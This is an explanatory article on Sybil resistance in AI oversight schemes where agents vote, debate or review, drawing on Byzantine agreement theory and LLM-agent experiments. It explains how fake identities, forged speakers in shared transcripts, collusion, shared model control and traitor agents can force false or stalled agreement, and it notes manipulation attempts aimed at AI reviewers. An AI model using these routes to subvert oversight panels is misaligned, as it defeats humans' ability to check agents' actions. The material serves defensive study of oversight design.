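# Sybil resistance in oversight schemes that rely on agreement among AI agents

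## How oversight by agreement works and how one actor can pose as many

Oversight by agreement is a way of supervising artificial intelligence (AI) in which several AI systems, called agents, must vote, argue, review one another's work or concur before a decision stands. The idea is older than AI. Juries and committees work this way, and so do computer networks that keep the same data on several machines in case one fails. In each case, the number of participants matters only if they really are separate.

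A Sybil attack breaks that condition because one operator presents many identities to a system that treats them as separate participants. An operator is the person, organisation or program that actually controls one or more agents. An identity is whatever the system counts as one participant, such as an account, a cryptographic key or a named voice in a transcript. The term comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, where Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that a network can almost never rule out the attack without a central authority to certify identities. Sybil resistance is a scheme's ability to keep making sound decisions when some of its identities are fake.

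Agreement among agents now matters in practice because people cannot check everything agents do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that humans cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, and lists AI-assisted oversight as one alternative, along with approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review.

### Four schemes

The simplest scheme is a voting panel, in which several agents judge the same item separately and the majority view stands. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to decide whether a solution to a science problem had reached its answer by a shortcut that skipped the analysis the problem tests. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. The paper used a vote because relying on GPT-5.2 alone would have produced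 nearly twice as many reported shortcuts as relying on Claude alone.

In a debate, two agents defend opposing answers, and judges read the transcript before they vote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development and another copy argue for a false one, with three turns each. Panels of three or seven weaker models then voted on which statement was true, either immediately or after discussing it.

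In peer review, agents assess work that other agents have produced. The Agents4Science conference of October 2025 took papers with an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48 of them. The reviewers' scores differed widely, with GPT-5 averaging 2.30 and Gemini 4.23. Agents also review software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents looks for bugs in nearly every code change at the company, but a human still decides whether to approve it.

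A consensus check allows an action to proceed only if enough agents approve it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the strictest version, which requires unanimity, on database queries written by language models. Committees of one to six models reviewed each query, and a single vote against it was enough to send it to human review. Single judges were erratic, and some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted fewer wrong queries but also blocked more correct ones, because each additional member could veto a query.

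### Why counting votes works, and when

The case for asking several agents rather than one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The voters are independent, so whether one is right has no bearing on how likely another is to be right. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

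If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them (at least five) will be right about 90% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than a single voter.

Now let an operator add fake identities that always vote for the wrong option, and let the rule require a strict majority of all votes. The fakes enlarge the total, but every correct vote still has to come from the original nine. With h honest voters, f fakes and a probability p that an honest voter is right, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of

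C(h, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(h − k)

over every whole number k that is greater than (h + f)/2 and no greater than h. C(h, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of h. For the nine voters the results are these:

| Fake identities | Total votes | Correct votes needed | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 73% |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 46% |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 20% |
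| 8 | 17 | 9 | 4% |
| 9 | 18 | 10 | 0% |

Even though the honest voters remain just as accurate, adding two fake voters removes almost all of the panel's advantage over a single voter. With four fakes, the panel does worse than a coin toss. With nine, the correct side cannot win, because the vote is tied even if every honest voter is right.

The theorem can also fail without an attacker. Voters who cast secret ballots and never speak to each other may still err together because they share what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls common causes, such as the same evidence, concepts, methods and distractions. If the nine voters were always right or wrong together, the panel would be right 70% of the time, the same as any one member. Real AI panels fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one panel of nine was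 equivalent to about two independent votes. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven. This is a weak test of the theorem, however, because the researchers had primed about half the judges with a false belief, and the theorem does not predict a gain from adding voters who are right only about half the time.

### Three routes to a false agreement

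The most direct way for one operator to pose as many is to register more agents. This is possible where membership is open, meaning that anyone can add identities and there is no fixed list of participants. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes this attack on systems whose safety depends on a quorum, the number of votes that a decision needs. The attacker starts up agents that look independent until they hold enough of the vote to approve a malicious action. Running another copy of a language model is cheap, so most of the attack's cost is whatever the system charges for admission.

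An operator may not need any accounts, though. When agents deliberate, each typically reads the discussion so far as a single text, where only a label at the start of each passage identifies the speaker. Anyone able to write into that text could forge extra speakers. The membership list would still be correct, because the false majority would exist only in the text the judges read.

Carro and colleagues measured how much a majority influences other judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of the judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Judges with the correct answer resisted the majority no better than judges with the wrong one. All the judges were real, so the experiment does not show whether forged ones would have as much influence.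 Agents can also encounter manipulation in the outside documents they read. An automated scan at Agents4Science caught two submissions containing attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers.

The remaining route is shared control. Agents can be separate on every list and in every transcript but still depend on one thing that somebody controls, such as a model, a prompt, a set of login credentials or the channel that delivers updates. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied a panel of a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, each with its own instructions. Each reads the others' arguments before giving a final verdict. All three are GPT-5.5, so anyone who controlled that model would control three votes.

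The obvious precaution is to mix models. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) used three judges from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families so that one model's quirks would be less likely to decide the verdict. This helps against an operator who controls only one of the families. It helps less with shared error, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixed juries given the same prompt still did worse than independent voters would.

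Control can also be shared above the level of the model. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two versions of a money transfer by an AI agent. Both have the same number of components, so counting them would not distinguish the versions. In the first, one party controls the agent, the service that checks the payment against policy, the credentials and the interface to the ledger, so the agent in effect authorises itself. In the second, an independent boundary prevents this.

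How many of these routes are open depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents, from a single organisation that governs all of them to open environments with no central authority. In a laboratory that launches every agent itself, no outsider can register, and the laboratory knows exactly how many agents it started. But if it started nine copies of one model, a flaw or hidden goal in that model is present in all nine, and an accurate membership list does not reveal it. Forged voices also remain possible as long as one agent, or a document from outside, can alter what the other agents read.

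### Sybil attacks, collusion and innocent correlation

Collusion is coordinated deviation by separate participants, who may have been bribed or have formed a cartel. It can produce false agreement without any fake participants. In the running example, suppose two of the nine voters agree to vote for the wrong option. A correct majority then needs five right votes from the remaining seven, which has a 65% chance, compared with 73% when the operator added two fakes. A defector does more damage than a fake because it removes an honest vote as well as adding a wrong one. Four defectors lower the chance to 17% and five lower it to zero, whereas an operator needed nine fakes to reach zero.

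In innocent correlation, the voters are separate and honest, but they make the same mistakes because they learned from the same material or are looking at the same misleading evidence. When their mistakes match perfectly, nine such voters provide only as much evidence as one.

An identity check addresses only the Sybil attack. At best it establishes that two identities belong to different operators, which stops one operator from voting several times. Bribed voters pass the check because they are who they claim to be, and so do unrelated companies that all rent the same model.

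The distinction also affects how many agents a scheme needs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a voting system for business tasks that treats a model's errors as incorrect but not hostile, so it requires 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones. The classical requirement is 3f + 1 when the faulty agents may be Byzantine, meaning that they may behave in any way, including lying and coordinating with others. The smaller number is reasonable if a trusted program counts the votes and no more than f agents err on the same task. Agents that aren't hostile can still violate the second condition, because a shared mistake can make more than f of them wrong at once.

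### Wrong decisions and stalled ones

An operator with fake votes may try to push through a wrong decision, or may settle for blocking any decision. Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means the scheme never makes a wrong decision, from liveness, which means it eventually reaches some decision.

Adding one fake to the nine voters makes ten votes, so a strict majority is six. The correct side reaches six 73% of the time, the same as against two fakes. With one fake, the wrong side wins 10% of the time, as it did with no fakes, and the other 17% of votes end in a five-five tie, so the fake harms only liveness. A second fake turns those ties into wrong decisions, so the wrong side wins 27% of the time.

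A unanimity rule moves the risk almost entirely to liveness. If the nine must all approve an action, a harmful one goes ahead only if all nine are wrong. The probability of that is about one in 50,000, and adding fake approvals does not raise it. A harmless action is approved by all nine only 4% of the time, and one fake that always refuses brings that to zero. The protection against harmful actions also depends heavily on independence, because nine copies that always err together would approve a harmful action 30% of the time.

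A scheme's safe default is what it does when agreement fails. It may halt, or pass the decision to a human, as in Ullah and Serwadda's design. With a good default, an attacker who blocks agreement creates extra work instead of harm, but that work falls on the human reviewers whose time the scheme was supposed to save. Some decisions have no harmless default. Declining to run a database query usually does little harm, but failing to agree on switching off a malfunctioning system leaves it running. Agents also often stall without much help from an attacker. When the language-model agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tried to settle on a common value, most of the failed attempts ended without any agreement.

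A large panel or a lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence until four questions are answered. Can anyone join, or only agents on a list that someone maintains? How much money, computing power or documentation must an operator provide for each extra identity? Can a given number of fake identities force a wrong decision, or only stall one? Does the design still work if participants that really are separate, and have passed every check, collude against it?

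## Byzantine agreement bounds and why they need a limit on identities

Suppose several processors must agree on one sensor reading, and a faulty one reports different values to different peers. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that n processors can agree despite f faulty ones if n is at least 3f + 1, and that no procedure works for a smaller group. Coping with one faulty processor therefore takes a group of at least four, though Lamport recalled in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed three were enough.

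The same researchers later retold the problem as a story about an army, which gave Byzantine faults their name. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe a commanding general who sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
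2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Each agent in a panel takes a turn as commander, and its "order" is its vote. If both conditions hold on every turn, all the honest agents finish with the same list of votes. They then reach the same decision if they all count those votes by the same fixed rule.

### Why three participants cannot tolerate one traitor

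A commander gives orders to two lieutenants, and the only possible orders are "attack" and "retreat". In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that his own order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because the second condition requires him to obey a loyal commander.

Now suppose that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he cannot tell which of the other two lied and must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things, which violates the first condition.

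The impossibility of three generals coping with one traitor extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then run it, each playing the parts of f generals. One traitor among the three would control only f parts, which the procedure tolerates, so three generals could cope with one traitor. They cannot, so no such procedure exists.

The problem becomes solvable with four participants. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant repeats it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the loyal ones each hold two true values and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they received, so they hold the same three values and reach the same decision. Larger groups need more rounds of relaying,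 f + 1 in all, and many more messages. The algorithm of Lamport and colleagues sends up to 154,440 messages to settle one commander's order among fourteen participants with four traitors, although participants can combine many of them.

A later proof by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt shows how closely the bound is related to the Sybil attack. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) presents the proof as a thought experiment with six machines in a ring. Each machine runs a supposedly correct procedure for three participants and communicates only with its two neighbours. The roles around the ring are commander, first lieutenant, second lieutenant, and then the same three again. One commander starts with the value 0 and the other with 1.

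Any two neighbours could equally well be the honest members of an ordinary group of three whose third member is a traitor simulating the other four machines, so the procedure must work for every neighbouring pair. The commander with 0 and the first lieutenant beside it must therefore output 0, while the commander with 1 and the second lieutenant beside it must output 1. But those two lieutenants are also neighbours and must output the same value. These requirements contradict each other, so the traitor can defeat the procedure by privately simulating four honest participants.

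### What signatures change

In the cases above, the traitor can misreport what somebody else said. Digital signatures prevent this because only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A lieutenant who sees "attack" and "retreat" both signed by the commander knows that the commander is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure in which each lieutenant adds a signature to every new order and passes it on. If messages arrive on time, the loyal lieutenants then agree on what a commander ordered, however many traitors there are.

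A vote still needs an honest majority. Suppose half of a group starts with "yes", the other half starts with "no", and everyone follows the procedure. The "yes" half cannot rule out that the "no" half are all traitors, in which case the right output is "yes". The "no" half likewise cannot rule out that the "yes" half are all traitors, so each half must stick to its own answer and the group fails to agree. Signatures do not help, because nobody in this example has forged anything.

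Signatures also help much less when messages can be late. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), proved that if participants cannot rely on a known limit on delays, they need n ≥ 3f + 1 even with signatures. Suppose a group is split into three equal parts, one made up of traitors, and all messages between the two honest parts are delayed. Each honest part must eventually decide without the other, because a silent third of the group may have failed. The traitors can then support one decision to the first honest part and a conflicting decision to the second. The same bound applies to a panel that cannot distinguish a slow agent from a dead one.

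The participants must also know one another's public keys before they start. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, cite an earlier proof that the one-third limit returns when participants lack this knowledge. A signature only links a message to a key, and an operator can generate as many keys as it likes, so a thousand valid signatures may all come from one operator.

### The bound as a budget

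The usual form of the bound hides what it means for a panel that strangers can join. Let h be the number of honest participants. The total n is h + f, so n ≥ 3f + 1 becomes

h ≥ 2f + 1.

Ten honest reviewers can tolerate four fakes, which require at least nine honest reviewers, but not five, which require at least eleven. Each extra fake requires two more honest reviewers, so an operator can defeat the agreement guarantee with about half as many fake identities as there are honest reviewers.

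| Setting | Condition | Fakes that ten honest reviewers survive |
|---|---|---|
| No signatures, messages arrive on time | h ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Signatures, no reliable limit on delays | h ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Signatures, public keys known in advance, messages arrive on time | h ≥ f + 1 | 9 |
| A trusted program collects and counts the votes | h ≥ f + 1 | 9 |

"Survive" here means only that the honest reviewers all reach the same decision and that, if they all started with the same answer, they decide on that answer. The last row describes many AI panels, where one program collects each agent's vote and no agent can tell different peers different things. Such a panel tolerates more fakes, but it depends entirely on that program.

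The bound applies equally to fakes and colluders, since a Byzantine participant may be either. However, bribing a member also reduces the number of honest members by one, while adding a fake does not. Without signatures, a ten-member panel can tolerate three defectors, because seven honest members remain and seven are needed. It cannot tolerate four, because only six remain and nine are needed.

All of these conditions also assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. Lamport and colleagues explain that, without signatures, this in practice requires fixed lines between the processors, so that a faulty processor cannot impersonate a working one. Agents that read a shared transcript have no such lines, so the bound does not apply if one agent can forge messages from another.

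### Douceur's case for a central authority

Under open membership the operator chooses f, so the bound is useless unless the group can tell whether two identities belong to different operators. Douceur studied when this is possible, using a model that favors the defenders, in which every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and everyone has working cryptography. Without a trusted agency, a participant can learn about a newcomer either by testing it directly or by relying on reports from identities it has already accepted.

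A direct test must demand something that one operator could not do alone for two identities. Douceur considers tests of communication, storage and computation. The tester can accept only replies that arrive within a short interval. It can also require each identity to store a large amount of unique, incompressible data and then ask for random excerpts. For computation, the tester picks a random value y, and the identity must find values x and z such that a hash of x, y and z together ends in a given number of zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the only method is trial and error. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

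These tests have two weaknesses. First, a test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an operator with a hundred times that participant's resources can pass it under a hundred identities. Second, the tester must test all identities at once, because otherwise an operator can reuse the same machine to pass under one name after another, without limit. Storage tests partly avoid this second problem, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data indefinitely, but the test then permanently occupies most of each participant's storage.

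Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. Suppose a newcomer gets in once ten accepted identities vouch for it. Ten dishonest operators can then admit as many fakes as they like, and so can one operator with enough resources to pass ten direct tests. If a hundred honest participants run their tests at different times, even an operator with only the minimum resources can divide them into ten groups of ten and show each group a different identity, so that all ten identities get enough participants to vouch for them. A system that tolerates faults in a third of its identities would then tolerate dishonesty in only a thirtieth of its operators.

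Douceur concludes that a system without a central authority needs nearly equal resources among all participants, simultaneous testing of all identities, and more identities vouching for each newcomer than there are failures in the system. He considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. The alternative is an authority that certifies identities, either explicitly or implicitly. One storage system he discusses derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address, so it relied implicitly on the body that allocates addresses. He warns that such implicit dependence is fragile, since a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the protection without any change to the storage system.

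### Why open membership rules out agreement

Douceur's argument is about telling identities apart, and it leaves open whether a protocol could reach agreement without doing so. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that no protocol can solve Byzantine agreement if operators can create unlimited identities, nothing else limits their power, and any nonzero fraction of operators may be dishonest. This holds whatever cryptographic tools the protocol uses, even if messages arrive on time, everyone stays online and the participants know exactly which operators exist.

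The proof compares three situations that look alike to the operators in them. There are eleven operators, and each starts with an answer of "yes" or "no". A correct protocol must make all honest operators give the same output, and if all eleven started with the same answer, that answer must be the output.

1. All eleven start with "no". Ten are honest. The eleventh ignores its own answer and runs ten fictitious participants that behave exactly like honest operators starting with "yes". The network now shows ten identities for each answer. Since all the real operators started with "no", the honest ones must output "no".
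2. One honest operator, P, starts with "no", and nine honest operators start with "yes". The dishonest operator runs nine fictitious participants for "no" and one for "yes". The network again shows ten for each answer, and P receives exactly the same messages as in the first situation. P must therefore output "no", and the nine others must agree with P.
3. All eleven start with "yes", but P is now dishonest too and behaves as if it had started with "no". The nine honest operators must output "yes". Yet everything they see is identical to the second situation, where they had to output "no".

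No protocol can satisfy all three. The proof uses at most two dishonest operators, so the same contradiction arises with 1,001 operators instead of eleven, even though less than 0.2% of them are then dishonest. Signatures do not help, because each fictitious participant has its own genuine key and nobody has to forge a signature.

The proof relies on participants being able to create identities freely. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point to a protocol by Khanchandani and Wattenhofer that reaches agreement among participants who do not know at the start who else is present. It works if each participant has exactly one identity, fewer than a third are dishonest, and messages arrive on time. A scheme can therefore do without a membership list if something else stops operators from creating extra identities.

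### Counting something scarce

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, face this problem because they let anyone take part. They address it by basing influence on a resource that is costly to acquire instead of on the number of identities. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, the resource is computing power. In Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's model, a participant with five units of computing power gets five random draws in each time step, and a good enough draw earns the right to add a block of transactions to the ledger. An operator who splits those five units among five identities still gets five draws. Under proof of stake, the resource is cryptocurrency that participants lock in escrow. Someone with a tenth of the locked currency has a tenth of the influence, however many identities they use.

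This avoids Douceur's first difficulty, since an operator with a hundred times the resources of another can no longer pass as a hundred equal participants, but it openly gives that operator a hundred times the weight. The bounds then apply to shares of the resource. When messages arrive on time, agreement is possible as long as dishonest operators hold less than half of it. Without a reliable limit on delays, a proof-of-stake protocol can still work if dishonest operators hold less than a third of the stake and every honest stakeholder stays online. Proof of work fails in that setting even if nobody is dishonest, because the protocol cannot distinguish participants who have left from participants whose messages are late.

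Even with a resource limit, agreement cannot be certain in the most open setting. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), an earlier paper by Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, proved that no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can solve Byzantine agreement there. Bitcoin guarantees agreement only with high probability.

### What an attack costs

Once influence depends on a resource, an attack costs money, but it may cost far less than the resource is worth. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, distinguish the cost of owning the resource from the cost of using it for a while. If anyone can enter or leave, competition pushes participants' total running costs per round towards their total reward per round, d. An attack that lasts T rounds and needs less than twice the existing total of the resource therefore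 costs less than 2dT. Suppose the machines that secure a ledger are worth $1 billion and the total reward is $10,000 a round. A ten-round attack of this kind then costs less than $200,000, because the attacker still has the machines afterwards.

The consequences of an attack therefore matter more. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, argued that an attacker with most of the computing power would do better to follow the rules, because attacking would undermine their own wealth. Budish and colleagues find little evidence that currency prices crash after such attacks. Even if prices did crash, honest holders would suffer as much as the attacker.

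A better deterrent would punish only the guilty. Some proof-of-stake systems try to do this through slashing, or confiscating the stake of participants who break the rules. The evidence is two conflicting votes signed with the same key. Honest participants must see this evidence and agree on the penalty before the attacker can withdraw the stake. Budish and colleagues proved that this can work against an attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake, if message delays have a known limit and honest stakeholders stay online. If delays have no known limit, no protocol can guarantee punishment of an attacker with a third or more, because the attacker may sell the stake before anyone notices. If honest participants may go offline, targeted punishment fails against an attacker with half the stake.

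Slashing also gives some protection against collusion. Budish and colleagues cite research arguing that, without targeted penalties, rational participants may accept small bribes to break the rules, even if the resulting collapse would cause them large losses, because one participant's refusal would not prevent it. With slashing, a bribe has to exceed the stake the participant would lose.

In AI oversight, slashing is limited by what counts as evidence. Two conflicting signed votes prove guilt, but silence does not, because the network may be at fault. An agent that sends everyone the same vote for a harmful action also leaves no proof of guilt. Slashing it would require someone to establish that the vote was wrong, which is the question the panel was supposed to answer.

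### What could be scarce for AI agents

These mechanisms were not designed for panels of AI agents, and the resources they count are poorly suited to them. Participants have extremely unequal access to computing power, the obvious candidate because every running copy of a model uses some. If the entry test is easy enough for someone with a single rented processor, the owner of a data centre can pass it thousands of times. Testing identities one after another also fails, because one running model can answer for each in turn. A test that only a capable model can pass has the same weakness, since whoever has one such model can copy it.

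Money is easier to count, so a scheme could require a deposit for each identity or weight votes by stake. An operator would gain no weight by splitting a stake. However, this gives the richest operator the most influence, and wealth doesn't indicate good judgment about whether an action is safe. The deposit would also have to match what is at risk. With a $100 deposit per identity, breaking a panel of ten honest reviewers costs $500 in settings where five fakes are enough and $1,000 where it takes ten, even if the decision concerns a $1 million payment.

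Other candidates are scarce only because an institution limits them. Douceur mentions a platform that ties each machine to a cryptographic key built into its hardware, which limits identities to the number of devices but relies on the company behind the platform. Accounts with a model provider likewise rely on the provider to limit them. Personhood credentials make use of the fact that humans are harder to copy than software, but they too need a trusted issuer.

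An organisation that runs all its own agents needs none of this, because it is the central authority and knows n exactly, but it still has to bound f. Budish and colleagues describe how a company would size a replicated database by estimating how likely more than f machines are to fail at once, then buying enough machines for that f. This works well when machines fail independently. In a panel of copies of one model, a shared flaw can make f equal to n, and then no number of copies satisfies n ≥ 3f + 1.

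### Agreement on a wrong answer

Meeting every condition guarantees only that a group will agree, not that its decision will be correct. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution only ensures that all the processors use the same ones. They also wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from pushing the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad.

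That assumption is a poor one for reviewers deciding whether a piece of code contains a security flaw, though it may be fair for generals choosing between two reasonable plans. If honest reviewers split evenly over whether the flaw exists, half of them are wrong. A few fake votes also have the most influence when the decision is close.

Participants in a Byzantine agreement protocol can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose four fakes join the nine honest voters from the earlier example, who are each right 70% of the time. That makes thirteen participants, which is exactly 3 × 4 + 1, so the protocol works as promised. All nine honest voters end up with the same list of thirteen votes and accept the same majority decision. If the fakes always vote for the wrong option, that decision is wrong 54% of the time.

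## Experiments in which language-model agents try to reach Byzantine agreement

The 3f + 1 bound guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and language-model agents usually don't follow one. Each agent's model generates a reply from a prompt and the other agents' messages, so experiments are needed to find out whether a group of them can agree.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of agents to settle on a whole number from 0 to 50. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. Each honest agent starts with a random number. In every round it reads a summary of the previous round, sends all the others a proposal with a short justification, and then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The outcome is valid if all honest agents hold the same number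 and at least one of them started with it.

The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. Of 600 runs without traitors, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. This task is trivial for ordinary software. Every agent sees every proposal, so they could agree at once by all adopting the lowest number from the first round.

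Some prompts warned that traitors might be present, although none were. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. Agreement also took about half as long without the warning. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar sensitivity to wording in a game where four agents earn the most if they all cooperate. In one version, each agent saw messages from only two of the other three. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction, and in every round when the prompt omitted both the restriction and the number of players.

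### Why the traitors mostly caused stalls

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four traitors to a group of eight honest agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of traitors. In theory, eight honest agents can tolerate three traitors, since the number of honest agents must be at least 2f + 1, where f is the number of traitors. In practice, the success rate collapsed with just one traitor. Most failed runs stalled until the fiftieth round, and few ended with an invalid result.

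This is less reassuring than it sounds, even though a scheme can respond to a stall with a safe default. The experiment hardly tests whether the traitors could have steered the group towards a particular number, because they were told only to prevent agreement and the rules counted a timeout as a win for them. The stopping rule also helped them, because it counted their votes. With three traitors there were eleven agents, and stopping took eight votes, so if the traitors always voted to continue, one hesitant honest agent was enough to keep the game going.

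The rules also made the traitors weaker than those in the classical theorems. A traitor had to send the same message to everyone, and it could not suppress messages or forge identities. The researchers launched every agent themselves, so they controlled the number of traitors. The results therefore describe a fixed group with some bad members, not a Sybil attack. If an operator could add a fifth traitor to a game with eight honest agents, stopping would take nine of the thirteen votes, and the operator could stall every game just by having the traitors vote to continue.

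### Trimming the extreme values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Fifteen honest agents had a fixed number of rounds to agree on a number, which did not have to be one any of them had started with. Some traitors pushed for high numbers and others for low ones to split the group.

Fifteen honest agents should be able to tolerate seven traitors, but these groups failed with far fewer. In one set of tests with ten runs per setting, they agreed in seven runs without traitors, one run with two traitors and three runs with four, though such small samples are noisy. With six traitors, none of the 30 runs ended in agreement, even when the runs lasted 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the agents were following a prompt and not a procedure that anyone had proved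 correct.

Anand and Pappas then added a simple program that deleted the f highest and f lowest proposals before honest agents saw them. With this program, the agents agreed in about 100% of runs.

Computer scientists developed such filters in the 1980s for machines that need to agree on a number, such as a sensor reading. In the classical version, each machine drops the f highest and f lowest values and then averages the rest. Suppose five honest participants report 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and f is 1:

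| Fakes reporting 50 | Average without the filter | Values left after trimming | Average after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 50 | 20 |

One fake can't move the trimmed average outside the range of honest values. The filter deletes the fake's value if it is the highest, and otherwise at least one honest value is as high or higher. The same reasoning applies at the low end. But if two fakes both report 50, the filter deletes only one of those values, and the average rises to 20, which is higher than any honest participant reported.

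A fake can have some influence without reporting an extreme value. If the single fake reports 14 instead of 50, the trimmed average is still 12.5. The filter kept working in the experiment even with more traitors than the theory allows, because the traitors always pushed towards the extremes and did not know about it. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that traitors who stayed within the range of honest values might evade the filter.

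In the main tests, the researchers set f to the true number of traitors, which a real defender would rarely know. An upper bound may be enough, since the agents agreed in all 30 runs with f fixed at 6 and zero, two or four traitors present. Somebody still has to guarantee that bound, and setting it high can remove more honest values, because the filter deletes 2f values whether or not they are fake. In the example with five honest values and no fakes, f = 2 leaves one value and f = 3 leaves none. Where membership is open, an operator only has to add f + 1 identities to exceed the bound.

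### Scoring written answers

A program can't sort arguments or code reviews from lowest to highest as it can numbers, so protocols for written answers score the answers first. The security of these protocols depends largely on who sets the scores.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) propose DecentLLMs, a system in which "worker" agents answer a question and a separate group of "evaluator" agents scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It chooses the answer with the best combined score.

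With only one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 15, 16 and 17 and two fakes give it 0, the average falls to 9.6 but the median is still 15. A third fake removes this protection. Half the scores are then 0, and every value from 0 to 15 has the same total distance to the six scores, so any of them is a median.

Jo and Park tested the system on a question with eight honest evaluators, most of them large 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. The workers were mostly small open models. Fake evaluators gave full marks to a sabotaged answer and zero to all the others. An honest answer won with up to six fakes, but the sabotaged answer won with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. This is probably because every evaluator pulls the geometric median towards its own scores with equal force. Seven identical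 fakes pull in the same direction, while honest evaluators that disagree about the details partly cancel one another out. The sabotaged answer was also easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. A plausible wrong answer would have earned higher scores from the honest evaluators and might have needed fewer fakes to win.

DecentLLMs assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. Jo and Park intend it for open blockchain platforms but do not say who would guarantee either honest majority. The agents' cryptographic keys cannot guarantee one.

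### Why self-reported confidence invites manipulation

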